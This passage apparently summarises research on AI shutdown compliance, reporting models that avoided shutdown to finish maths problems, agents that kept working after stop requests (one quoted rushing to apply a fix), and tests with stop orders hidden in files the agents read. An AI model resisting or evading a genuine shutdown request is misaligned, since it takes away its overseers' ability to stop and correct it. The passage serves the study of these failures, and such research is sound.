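Thorstad discusses an experiment in which o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 had no instruction to allow shutdown and avoided it in 88% to 95% of runs in order to finish some maths problems. Adding that instruction to the prompt reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

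In a larger test, *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) took records of AI agents doing software tasks, cut each one off at a random point, inserted a request to stop, and let a model respond. Because they inserted the request regardless of what was happening in the task, they intervened on the request, so their results estimate obedience in Carey and Everitt's sense. The results don't measure vigilance, because a model that starts from another agent's record has had no chance to discourage people from asking it to stop.

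In 63,000 tests, seven models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on one benchmark, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate, 11.7% on the second benchmark. Some models wrote that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Kimi K3, told to stop because its budget was almost gone, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

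The models in these tests could check a digital signature to verify that a request came from their operator. Without that option, Qwen's rate on the second benchmark was 47.5%, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 0% to 23%. Continuing isn't always wrong when a model can't check, because an attacker could have written the message. When Biyani and colleagues hid requests to stop in files that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs, Fable 5 in one and Qwen in none. To obey people without obeying every text that looks like an order, an AI has to find out what caused the text. The signature check lets it do so, but in the developer sessions 60.8% of the failures came after the check had confirmed the request was genuine.
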